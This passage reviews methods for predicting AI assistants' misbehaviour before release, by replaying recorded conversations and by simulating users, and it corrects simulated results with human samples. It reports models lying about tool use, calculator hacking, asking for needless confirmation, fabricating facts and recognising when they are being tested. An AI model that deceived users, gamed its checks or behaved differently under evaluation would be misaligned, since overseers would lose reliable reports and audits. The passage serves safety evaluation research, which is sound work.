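Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first set before the model's release, then improved the method and registered a second set six weeks later, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

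### What the forecasts got right

The team compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between two models, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

Replay's advantage over the difficult prompts is real but smaller than it looks. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model scored perfectly and the prompts therefore predicted no change. Replay got the direction right all three times, but from only a handful of bad replies. Without extremism, replay was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10. With smaller changes included, the scores are 20 out of 27 for replay and 16 out of 27 for the difficult prompts.

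Replay also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
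|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the most impressive result, because the team could have known before the release that lying about tools would triple. An audit of replayed conversations would also have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in the period, so catching it is weak evidence about how many others an audit would catch.

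Replayed conversations also rarely looked like tests to GPT-5.2. When asked to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for each group of conventional tests. But the conventional tests were easy to spot because they included exam questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. Nobody compared replay with a good user simulator. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations from its own deployment, whereas a new model would be continuing conversations that contain an older model's replies.

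### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest rival forecast is that nothing will change. Overall, replay did no better than this. The team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result:

loss = −(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)) / *N*

where *p* is the forecast rate and *K* the number of replies with the behaviour among *N* real ones. Replay had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66 in a test of whether replay was better). Calculator hacking accounts for nearly 90% of the difference, yet replay would have come out slightly behind even without it.

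Williams and colleagues point out that replay gave a better estimate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is useful to know, but it doesn't make replay a good forecast overall. Assuming no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before a release which categories will change. A team that sees replay predict a large rise has to decide whether the model or the replay method caused it.

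The calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three. A company that used the forecast to decide whether to fix this behaviour would have made the wrong decision.

In the blind forecasts, replay estimated the rate better than the difficult prompts did in 8 of 9 categories. The team then found a mistake in how they had calculated the estimates from the difficult prompts, and correcting it reduced the result to 6 of 9 (p = 0.047). They had already seen the outcomes by then, so they don't count the corrected result as confirmed.

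### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because GPT-5.4's users wrote different things from GPT-5.2's, or because the replay set-up differed from the real ChatGPT. To separate these causes, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after the release. Let *r*(old) be the misbehaviour rate when GPT-5.4 continues prefixes from GPT-5.2's users, *r*(new) the rate when it continues prefixes from its own users, and *R* the rate in real use. Then

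*r*(old) / *R* = [*r*(old) / *r*(new)] × [*r*(new) / *R*]

The first factor on the right is the error from the prefixes, because only the prefixes differ. The second is the error from the environment, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. If the first were 0.5 and the second 2, the errors would cancel and the forecast would be exactly right, so a good forecast doesn't prove that either part is accurate.

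The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the software behind ChatGPT, and has since fixed the problem. This is encouraging because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will write.

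No full forecast has yet shown that the fix works. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used it to replay GPT-5.4 conversations, but then changed the method so much that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with real use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports a median environment error of 1.5 for GPT-5.5, with several errors too large to be due to chance.

The age of the recordings also matters. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, although some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

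### When the assistant uses tools

Tools make the environment much harder to reproduce. If the kettle shop's new assistant looks up an order mentioned in a conversation from March, the order may have changed since then. If it issues a refund during the test, a real customer gets the money.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used the company's coding agent, Codex. The tool simulator could see the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that day, search a database of past tool responses, and use read-only access to network services. The simulated sessions had a realism win rate of 49.5% with these resources and 11.6% without them. The team had tuned the simulator against the judge over eight rounds, while also strengthening the judge, so it might score lower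 with a different judge.

Later results were a little worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks, in which the simulated session won 42.6% of comparisons. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions. Real users' messages are evidently not enough to make a test look real if a model generates the rest of the session.

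The original sessions came from several models, so Astra might also have been more suspicious than those models were in real use. Awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain the main finding, that Astra took about half as many seriously misaligned actions as Sol (34 against 73). The difference grew slightly when OpenAI removed every task in which either model had written about being tested.

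Replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5. Real use provides some confirmation, since OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' sessions.

### The user answered a different assistant

Replay can test only a new assistant's next reply, because the user's later messages respond to the old assistant, as in the earlier restaurant-booking example. Ending the recording at a later point doesn't solve this. If the kettle shop's old assistant always asked for the order number, the customer has already given it by that point, so a new assistant that would have asked for the date of purchase no longer needs to ask for it.

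The earlier replies in a prefix also come from the old assistant. A model that would give in to an insistent customer over ten turns may look firm if the old assistant wrote the first nine replies and refused each time. A model may also have to continue from a false promise that it would never have made.

Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. They describe these experiments as preliminary and give no figures. The result is plausible for their purpose, because they sampled messages from every stage of a conversation and counted misbehaviour per reply. Their analysis of the two sources of error also supports it. Prefixes from GPT-5.4's own users include any reactions those users wrote to GPT-5.4, yet using GPT-5.2's prefixes instead never changed a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5.

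But those were two similar models in the same product. The finding doesn't apply to success rates, which depend on the whole conversation, or to an assistant that takes conversations in a new direction. OpenAI still uses simulated users to test long conversations about mental health, because some problems appear only after many exchanges. OpenAI reports that in these deliberately difficult tests, 97.7% of GPT-5.4's replies in conversations about self-harm were safe, compared with 85.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

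### Replaying WildChat

Few groups outside the AI companies have recent conversations to replay, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat conversations could be used instead. They had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with those in ChatGPT.

The forecasts were off by a factor of roughly three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, which is surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old. In Williams and colleagues' comparison across three models, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

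WildChat is less useful for comparing models. Replaying its conversations correctly showed which model had the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the replays did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, so old conversations can reveal a failure that no model had when people wrote them.

Sheahan and Carroll associate six categories with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. They found errors in these categories about 37 times as large as in the others. But these six are among the eight misalignment categories, whose average error was only 3.6. The average would be much higher if all six errors were 37 or more, so the two figures must come from different ways of averaging. The 37 probably reflects a few very large ratios, which arise easily when one of the rates is close to zero.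 Still, WildChat's conversations clearly provide little evidence about agents, because they are short and involve no tools.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning, which makes it harder for their graders to recognise dishonesty. In the study, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0 and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. The study also ran the models with the same safety systems as ChatGPT, so an outside group that uses a model through its API may get different replies.

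### Why WildChat and Petri rank models alike

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 of its prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published Petri audit scores for serious misconduct.

The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models, as they would if a single model were two places out of position. This agreement is striking because one method uses ordinary messages from real people and a single reply, while the other uses long conversations that a model invented.

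Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Models that misbehave more in small ways may also misbehave more in serious ones, in which case ordinary messages measure both. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, and reflect serious misconduct less than its scenarios suggest.

The second explanation seems at least as likely, because serious misconduct is rare and an average over many scenarios mostly reflects common behavior. Much of the agreement could also be due to release date. Newer models tended to score better on both measures, so both would rank newer models above older ones. A better test would compare models released at about the same time and use only Petri's scores for behaviors like deception or resisting oversight.

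The judge was an OpenAI model, so it could have favoured the OpenAI models it was judging. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the models' order, but both judges could share the same preference. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from the models' release dates.

An audit with simulated users can rank models much as real messages do, even though a judge can easily tell its conversations from real ones. However, the result gives no evidence that the rates such an audit measures are accurate.

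### Choosing between replay and simulation

The two methods fail in different places.

| | Replay | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whatever people recently used the assistant for, including things nobody thought to test | Whatever the researcher thought to specify |
| Rare events | Appear only if the recordings contain them | Available on request, but without their frequency |
| Later turns | None after the new reply | The user reacts to the new system |
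| Privacy | Requires storing and processing people's conversations | Requires none to run, though checking the simulator does |
| Access | The company that runs the assistant, or anyone with public data | Anyone |

OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Replaying more old conversations also won't help measure failures that depend on a feature the old assistant didn't have.

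Evaluators would make better use of the recordings if they replayed more of the conversations in which trouble is likely and then corrected for the uneven sample. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions. In the earlier example, one kettle customer in 400 threatens legal action, and the assistant promises those customers a forbidden refund 20% of the time. If the shop replays 1,000 random conversations, it has a 61% chance of seeing no forbidden promises. If it instead finds 100 recorded threats and replays those, it should see about 20 forbidden promises. It can then multiply the 20% rate by 1/400 to estimate that the assistant makes a forbidden promise in one of every 2,000 kettle conversations.

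This works only if the shop has guessed correctly where the failures are. Suppose it also replays 900 other conversations and finds no failures. The failure rate among customers like these could still be as high as one in 300, which would make the true total several times the estimate.

### Starting from a real prefix and simulating onward

An evaluation can also combine replay and simulation in one conversation. The shop takes the beginning of a real conversation, has the new assistant reply, and then has a simulator write the customer's next messages. The customer's problem and manner come from a real person, and the simulator can imitate that person's own messages, which usually contain more detail than a profile extracted from logs.

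Simulating fewer turns also limits the simulator's error. By the bound given earlier, a difference of 5% per message can change a score by up to 40 points over ten simulated turns, but by no more than about 14 over three. This covers only the simulator's part of the error, since the recorded prefix still reflects the old assistant. Cutting the recording earlier lets the new assistant shape more of the conversation but requires more simulated turns.

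Showing the simulator the rest of the recording would help, just as OpenAI's tool simulator had access to the original session. If the recorded customer later mentioned buying the kettle last Tuesday, the simulated customer could give that date when the new assistant asks for it. But the simulator may volunteer the date at once, as assistants prompted to play users tend to do.

The shop can test this set-up before trusting it by running the same prefixes with the old assistant and a simulated customer, then comparing the results with the recordings. If the assistant's settings and tools are the same as they were in the recordings, any difference beyond chance comes from the simulator. If simulated customers accept a refusal in 80% of these conversations and the recorded customers did so in 50%, the simulator is too agreeable to test how the new assistant handles an argument.

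## Correcting simulated results with a small human sample

A team whose simulator is too agreeable can use the results without fixing the simulator first. The team can run many tasks with simulated users, have people do a random sample of the same tasks, and use the difference between the human and simulated results on that sample to correct the overall simulated result.

Suppose the kettle shop's returns assistant succeeds in 76% of 5,000 simulated tasks. The shop draws another 200 tasks at random from the same pool and runs each one twice, once with a person and once with the simulator. On these shared tasks, the assistant succeeds 62% of the time with people and 75% of the time with the simulator. Simulation therefore adds about 13 points, and the corrected success rate is

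0.76 − (0.75 − 0.62) = 0.63

Rearranging the sum makes it clearer where the information comes from:

0.62 + (0.76 − 0.75) = 0.63

The estimate starts from the human result and uses the simulator only to adjust for the shared tasks being slightly harder than the other 5,000. People would probably have succeeded slightly more often on the other tasks.

This is prediction-powered inference, a 2023 method for combining a few real measurements with many predictions from a model. Here the simulated results are the predictions. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give a more general version with a weight λ:

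estimate = *Ȳ* + λ × (*f̄*ₙ′ − *f̄*ₙ)

where *Ȳ* is the success rate with people on the shared tasks, *f̄*ₙ the simulated rate on the same tasks, and *f̄*ₙ′ the simulated rate on the others. A weight of 1 gives the 0.63 above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator.

The correction removes the simulator's bias because both sets of tasks are random draws from one pool, so the two simulated rates are equal on average, however wrong they are. Even a simulator that produced results at random would leave the estimate unbiased, though the estimate from any single sample of 200 can still be off by chance.

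Simulated results need correcting even when the simulator is accurate. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. An analysis that used the labels uncorrected was biased by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Even rare errors can have this effect if they are concentrated in one of the groups being compared.

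### When the correction costs more than it saves

Removing the bias can make the estimate noisier than the human results alone. With full weight, and with *n* shared tasks and *N* others, its variance is

σ_f² / *N* + (σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f) / *n*

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the human and simulated results. The correlation ρ is high if the tasks that fail with people are mostly those that fail in simulation. For results that are either success or failure, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.485 for people and 0.433 for the simulator.

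With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.039. The 200 human results alone have a standard error of 0.034, so the shop would have had a more precise estimate if it had ignored its 5,000 simulated tasks. With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to 0.026.

The break-even point follows from setting the variance equal to σ_Y²/*n*, the variance of the human results alone. The correction helps if

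ρ > (σ_f / 2σ_Y) × (1 + *n*/*N*)

which is about 0.46 here, or 0.45 if the shop could run unlimited simulated tasks.

Choosing the weight to suit the simulator avoids the loss. The variance is lowest when

λ = ρσ_Y / (σ_f × (1 + *n*/*N*))

and the shop can estimate everything in this formula from its own results. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic prove that in large samples the tuned estimate is never less precise than the human results alone. The table gives the figures for the kettle shop.

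| Correlation | Standard error, full weight | Tuned weight | Standard error, tuned weight | Equivalent number of people's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.22 | 0.034 | 208 |
| 0.3 | 0.039 | 0.32 | 0.033 | 219 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.54 | 0.030 | 263 |
| 0.7 | 0.026 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 378 |

A correlation of 0.7 would be exceptional, because when the success rates are 62% with people and 75% in simulation, the correlation can't exceed 0.74. Reaching that maximum would require every task that succeeded with a person to succeed in simulation too.

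Studies of simulated people have found much lower correlations. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models that imitated particular people from detailed personal information. The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those people's own. Hullman and colleagues report that in one experiment on moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped at most as much as adding 1,275 human decisions. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

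Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They simulated answers to American survey questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, and corrected them with 100 people's answers. Without correction, the four simulation methods were off by 35% to 86% on average. A crude baseline that reused people's previous diet records or picked answers at random was off by only 24%.

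Giving the simulated answers full weight in the correction reduced the effective sample size by 32–43% on average, which is equivalent to discarding that share of the human answers. Tuning the weights instead increased the effective sample size by 1–7% on average, and by 14% in the best single result. The tuned weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, depending on the question, so the simulated answers had little influence on the estimates.

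These were survey answers. Simulated and human results may correlate better on assistant tasks because some tasks are hard for everyone. The question-answering study by Chang and colleagues seems to support this, with correlations of up to 0.65, but it compares the average of ten simulated conversations with the average of at least five human answers for each question. Single conversations would correlate less because they vary more by chance.

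The shop can make use of the same effect, since simulated runs are cheap. Suppose a single simulated run correlates at 0.3 with the human results, and two simulated runs of the same task correlate at 0.5 with each other. Averaging ten simulated runs per task raises the correlation with the human results to about 0.40. The averages also vary less than single runs, which lowers the break-even point to 0.34. Even at full weight, the correction would then give a slightly better estimate than the human results alone.

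Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human data to estimate the bias would do just as well using that data alone. The kettle shop often would. At the *SimulatorArena* prices of 9 cents for a simulated conversation and $5.33 for a human one, 5,200 simulated tasks cost $468. They replace 19 human conversations (about $101) if the correlation is 0.3, and 178 (about $949) if it is 0.7. A shop with a weak simulator should use it to find failures, and report the success rate measured in human conversations.

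The correction also helps little with rare failures. If the assistant promises a forbidden refund once in 2,000 conversations, a sample of 200 conversations with people has a 90% chance of containing no such promise, in which case the shop has nothing to correct with.

### Correcting a comparison between two versions

A correction measured on one version of an assistant may be wrong for another, so people need to test both versions. In an earlier example, the true success rates were 0.60 for version A and 0.55 for version B, and the simulated rates were 0.65 and 0.70. If people tested only version A, the shop would find a bias of 0.05 and subtract it from both simulated rates. Version B would still wrongly come first, with a corrected rate of 0.65 against 0.60 for version A.

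Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, studies when such comparisons can be corrected by learning how human results depend on simulated ones. One condition is that a given simulated result is equally strong evidence about human results for both versions. This condition fails in the kettle example because version B needs an order number that simulated customers always supply, so a simulated success with B is weaker evidence that a person would succeed. Persson gives a test that can detect this failure, but the test also needs human results.

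In data from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of experiments on a news website, the uncorrected simulation recovered only 39% of the effect measured with people. Persson's correction eliminated the difference. Multiplying every simulated effect by a fixed number wouldn't work, because simulations can understate or overstate an effect. Hullman and colleagues cite two large comparisons with published experiments, and models exaggerated the effects in both.

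*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) reports a larger reduction in the number of people needed than the survey study, up to 30% for the same statistical power with the best method. It used five simulated ratings for each human one to help decide which of two items people rate more highly. Overall averages of the models' predictions improved the test when the predictions were accurate, as in one film-rating dataset, but could make it worse when they were noisy, as in a joke-rating dataset.

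Simulation may reduce the human data needed to compare two versions of an assistant, A and B, by less than the correlation between human and simulated results for one version suggests. If people try both versions on the same tasks, the reduction depends on whether A beats B in simulation on the same tasks where it beats B with people. A simulator can predict which tasks are hard for both versions without predicting which tasks A does better on.

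### Choosing the tasks and the people

If the shop gives people only the tasks that are easiest to explain, it learns the simulator's bias only on those tasks. It should draw tasks at random within each domain and difficulty level, and set the difficulty levels using separate simulated runs. If it reuses the same runs, tasks that failed by chance end up in the hardest group, a problem that complicated the comparison by Seshadri and colleagues.

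The shop may want to sample some groups more heavily. If a fifth of its tasks are hard, a proportional sample of 200 contains 40 of them, and the success rate on hard tasks has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If 100 of the 200 are hard, the margin is about 10 points. The shop then has to give the hard tasks a weight of one fifth when it calculates the overall rate, because they would otherwise count for half.

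The sample also has to include enough people from every group the claim covers, because an overall correction can make one group's estimate worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied a single correction to simulated diets, the error fell for six of seven groups but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. If an assistant's simulated success rate is right for one group of customers and ten points too high for another, the shop needs a separate correction for each group.

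For a given number of conversations, covering many tasks once is better than covering a few repeatedly, because tasks differ in difficulty. Some repetition is still useful, because comparing groups of people on the same tasks, as Zhou and colleagues did, shows how well a simulator could do at best.

If each participant does several tasks, their results aren't independent. Suppose 50 people do four tasks each, and each person's results have a correlation of 0.1 with one another. The standard error of the human success rate is then 0.039 instead of 0.034, so the shop needs to account for the grouping when it calculates the margin of error.

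If the human sample consists of paid participants, the corrected results estimate how paid participants would respond. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that adjust for a sample that doesn't match the population, if the researcher can model either who took part or how people respond. These methods can adjust for having too many young participants, but not for a sample in which nobody has the actual problem, such as a broken kettle.

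Improving the simulator and measuring its bias require separate human data. Suppose the shop rewrites its prompt until the simulated rate on the 200 shared tasks falls from 75% to 63%, almost the human rate. Part of that drop is specific to those tasks, so on the other 5,000 the rate falls only to 72%. The formula now gives 0.62 + (0.72 − 0.63) = 0.71, a worse estimate than before the rewrite.

Chang and colleagues kept their fine-tuning and test questions separate for this reason, and Kruff and colleagues provide 45 search sessions for developing a simulator and another 35 for testing it, with the last query of each test session withheld. Krsteski and colleagues tried several splits of 1,000 human responses and found the lowest error when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. They tested this on only one survey, so the best split for conversations may be different.

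### What agreement between simulators can show

Testing with several simulators costs much less than recruiting people. For example, Suh and colleagues trained the assistants mentioned earlier against different simulators, then tested each assistant with all the simulators and some of the assistants with people.

The table shows average scores out of 100 from model judges. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because some simulators make it easier for any assistant to score well.

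| Simulator used for testing | Untrained assistant | Trained with the basic role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned on WildChat | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later WildChat data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The basic role-player rated the two trained assistants almost equally, while the fine-tuned simulators scored them nearly ten points apart. People also saw a difference, preferring the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator in 57% of comparisons.

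Testing with a new simulator helps because an assistant can learn to exploit the habits of the one it trained with. Those habits are less common in a different simulator, so part of the apparent improvement disappears. The fine-tuned simulators are also less cooperative than role-players, as real users are. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator outperformed one trained with a role-player. Its lead grew as conversations got longer when both were tested with the fine-tuned simulator, but stayed about the same when they were tested with a role-player.

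However, all the simulators overrated the assistant trained with the basic role-player. Each scored it 12 to 20 points above the untrained one, while people showed no clear preference between the two. A team that relied on agreement between simulators would have reported a large improvement that people didn't notice.

This could be because Suh and colleagues built all the simulators from the same Qwen model, and because the judges that scored these conversations were the ones whose scores the assistants had been trained to raise. The judges may be the larger problem. When three other models judged the assistants' replies to real WildChat conversations, the same assistant beat the untrained one in only 55% of comparisons.

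The human test has limits too. The participants did only writing tasks, such as blog posts and personal statements. In the automatic comparison on WildChat conversations, training with the fine-tuned simulator helped most in creative writing and had no significant benefit in maths or coding. Participants also saw two replies at every turn and continued from the one they preferred, so no one had a whole conversation with only one assistant.

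Simulators can agree and still share an error. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A team can use these disagreements to choose which tasks to give to human participants, as long as it also includes a random sample of the tasks on which the simulators agree.

### A reporting checklist

Readers can judge a simulated result only if they know how the team produced and checked it. Kruff and colleagues note that a simulator for training an assistant must meet different requirements than one for evaluating it, so a report should start by stating the conclusion the simulator is meant to support. It should also report textual and outcome checks separately, since a simulator can pass one and fail the other.

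| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Conclusion supported | Which of the five kinds of conclusion it is, and for which users and tasks. For example: "With paid adult testers, the assistant completes 62% of return tasks (95% interval 56–69%)." |
| Simulator and version | The exact model and date, sampling settings, any fine-tuning data, and whether other simulators gave the same result |
| Prompt | The full text, the source of any profiles, what the simulator knew about the task, and the rules for ending or discarding conversations |
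| Tested system | The version, its instructions and tools, and how the team scored success |
| Human comparison group | Who took part, how the team recruited and paid them, how many people and conversations there were, and how the team chose the tasks |
| Textual checks | Differences in message length, dialogue acts and variety between users, and the accuracy of a classifier on whole conversations |
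| Outcome checks | Success rates with people and simulators on the same tasks, by domain, difficulty and user group; for a corrected rate, also the correlation and the weight |
| Separation of data | Which human conversations the team used to improve the simulator and which to judge it |
| Wording floor, for probes | The accuracy of a word-count classifier on the same split, and the probe's accuracy on real conversations |
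| Signs of test recognition, for safety audits | How often the tested system mentioned a test, and the realism win rate with the judge's name |
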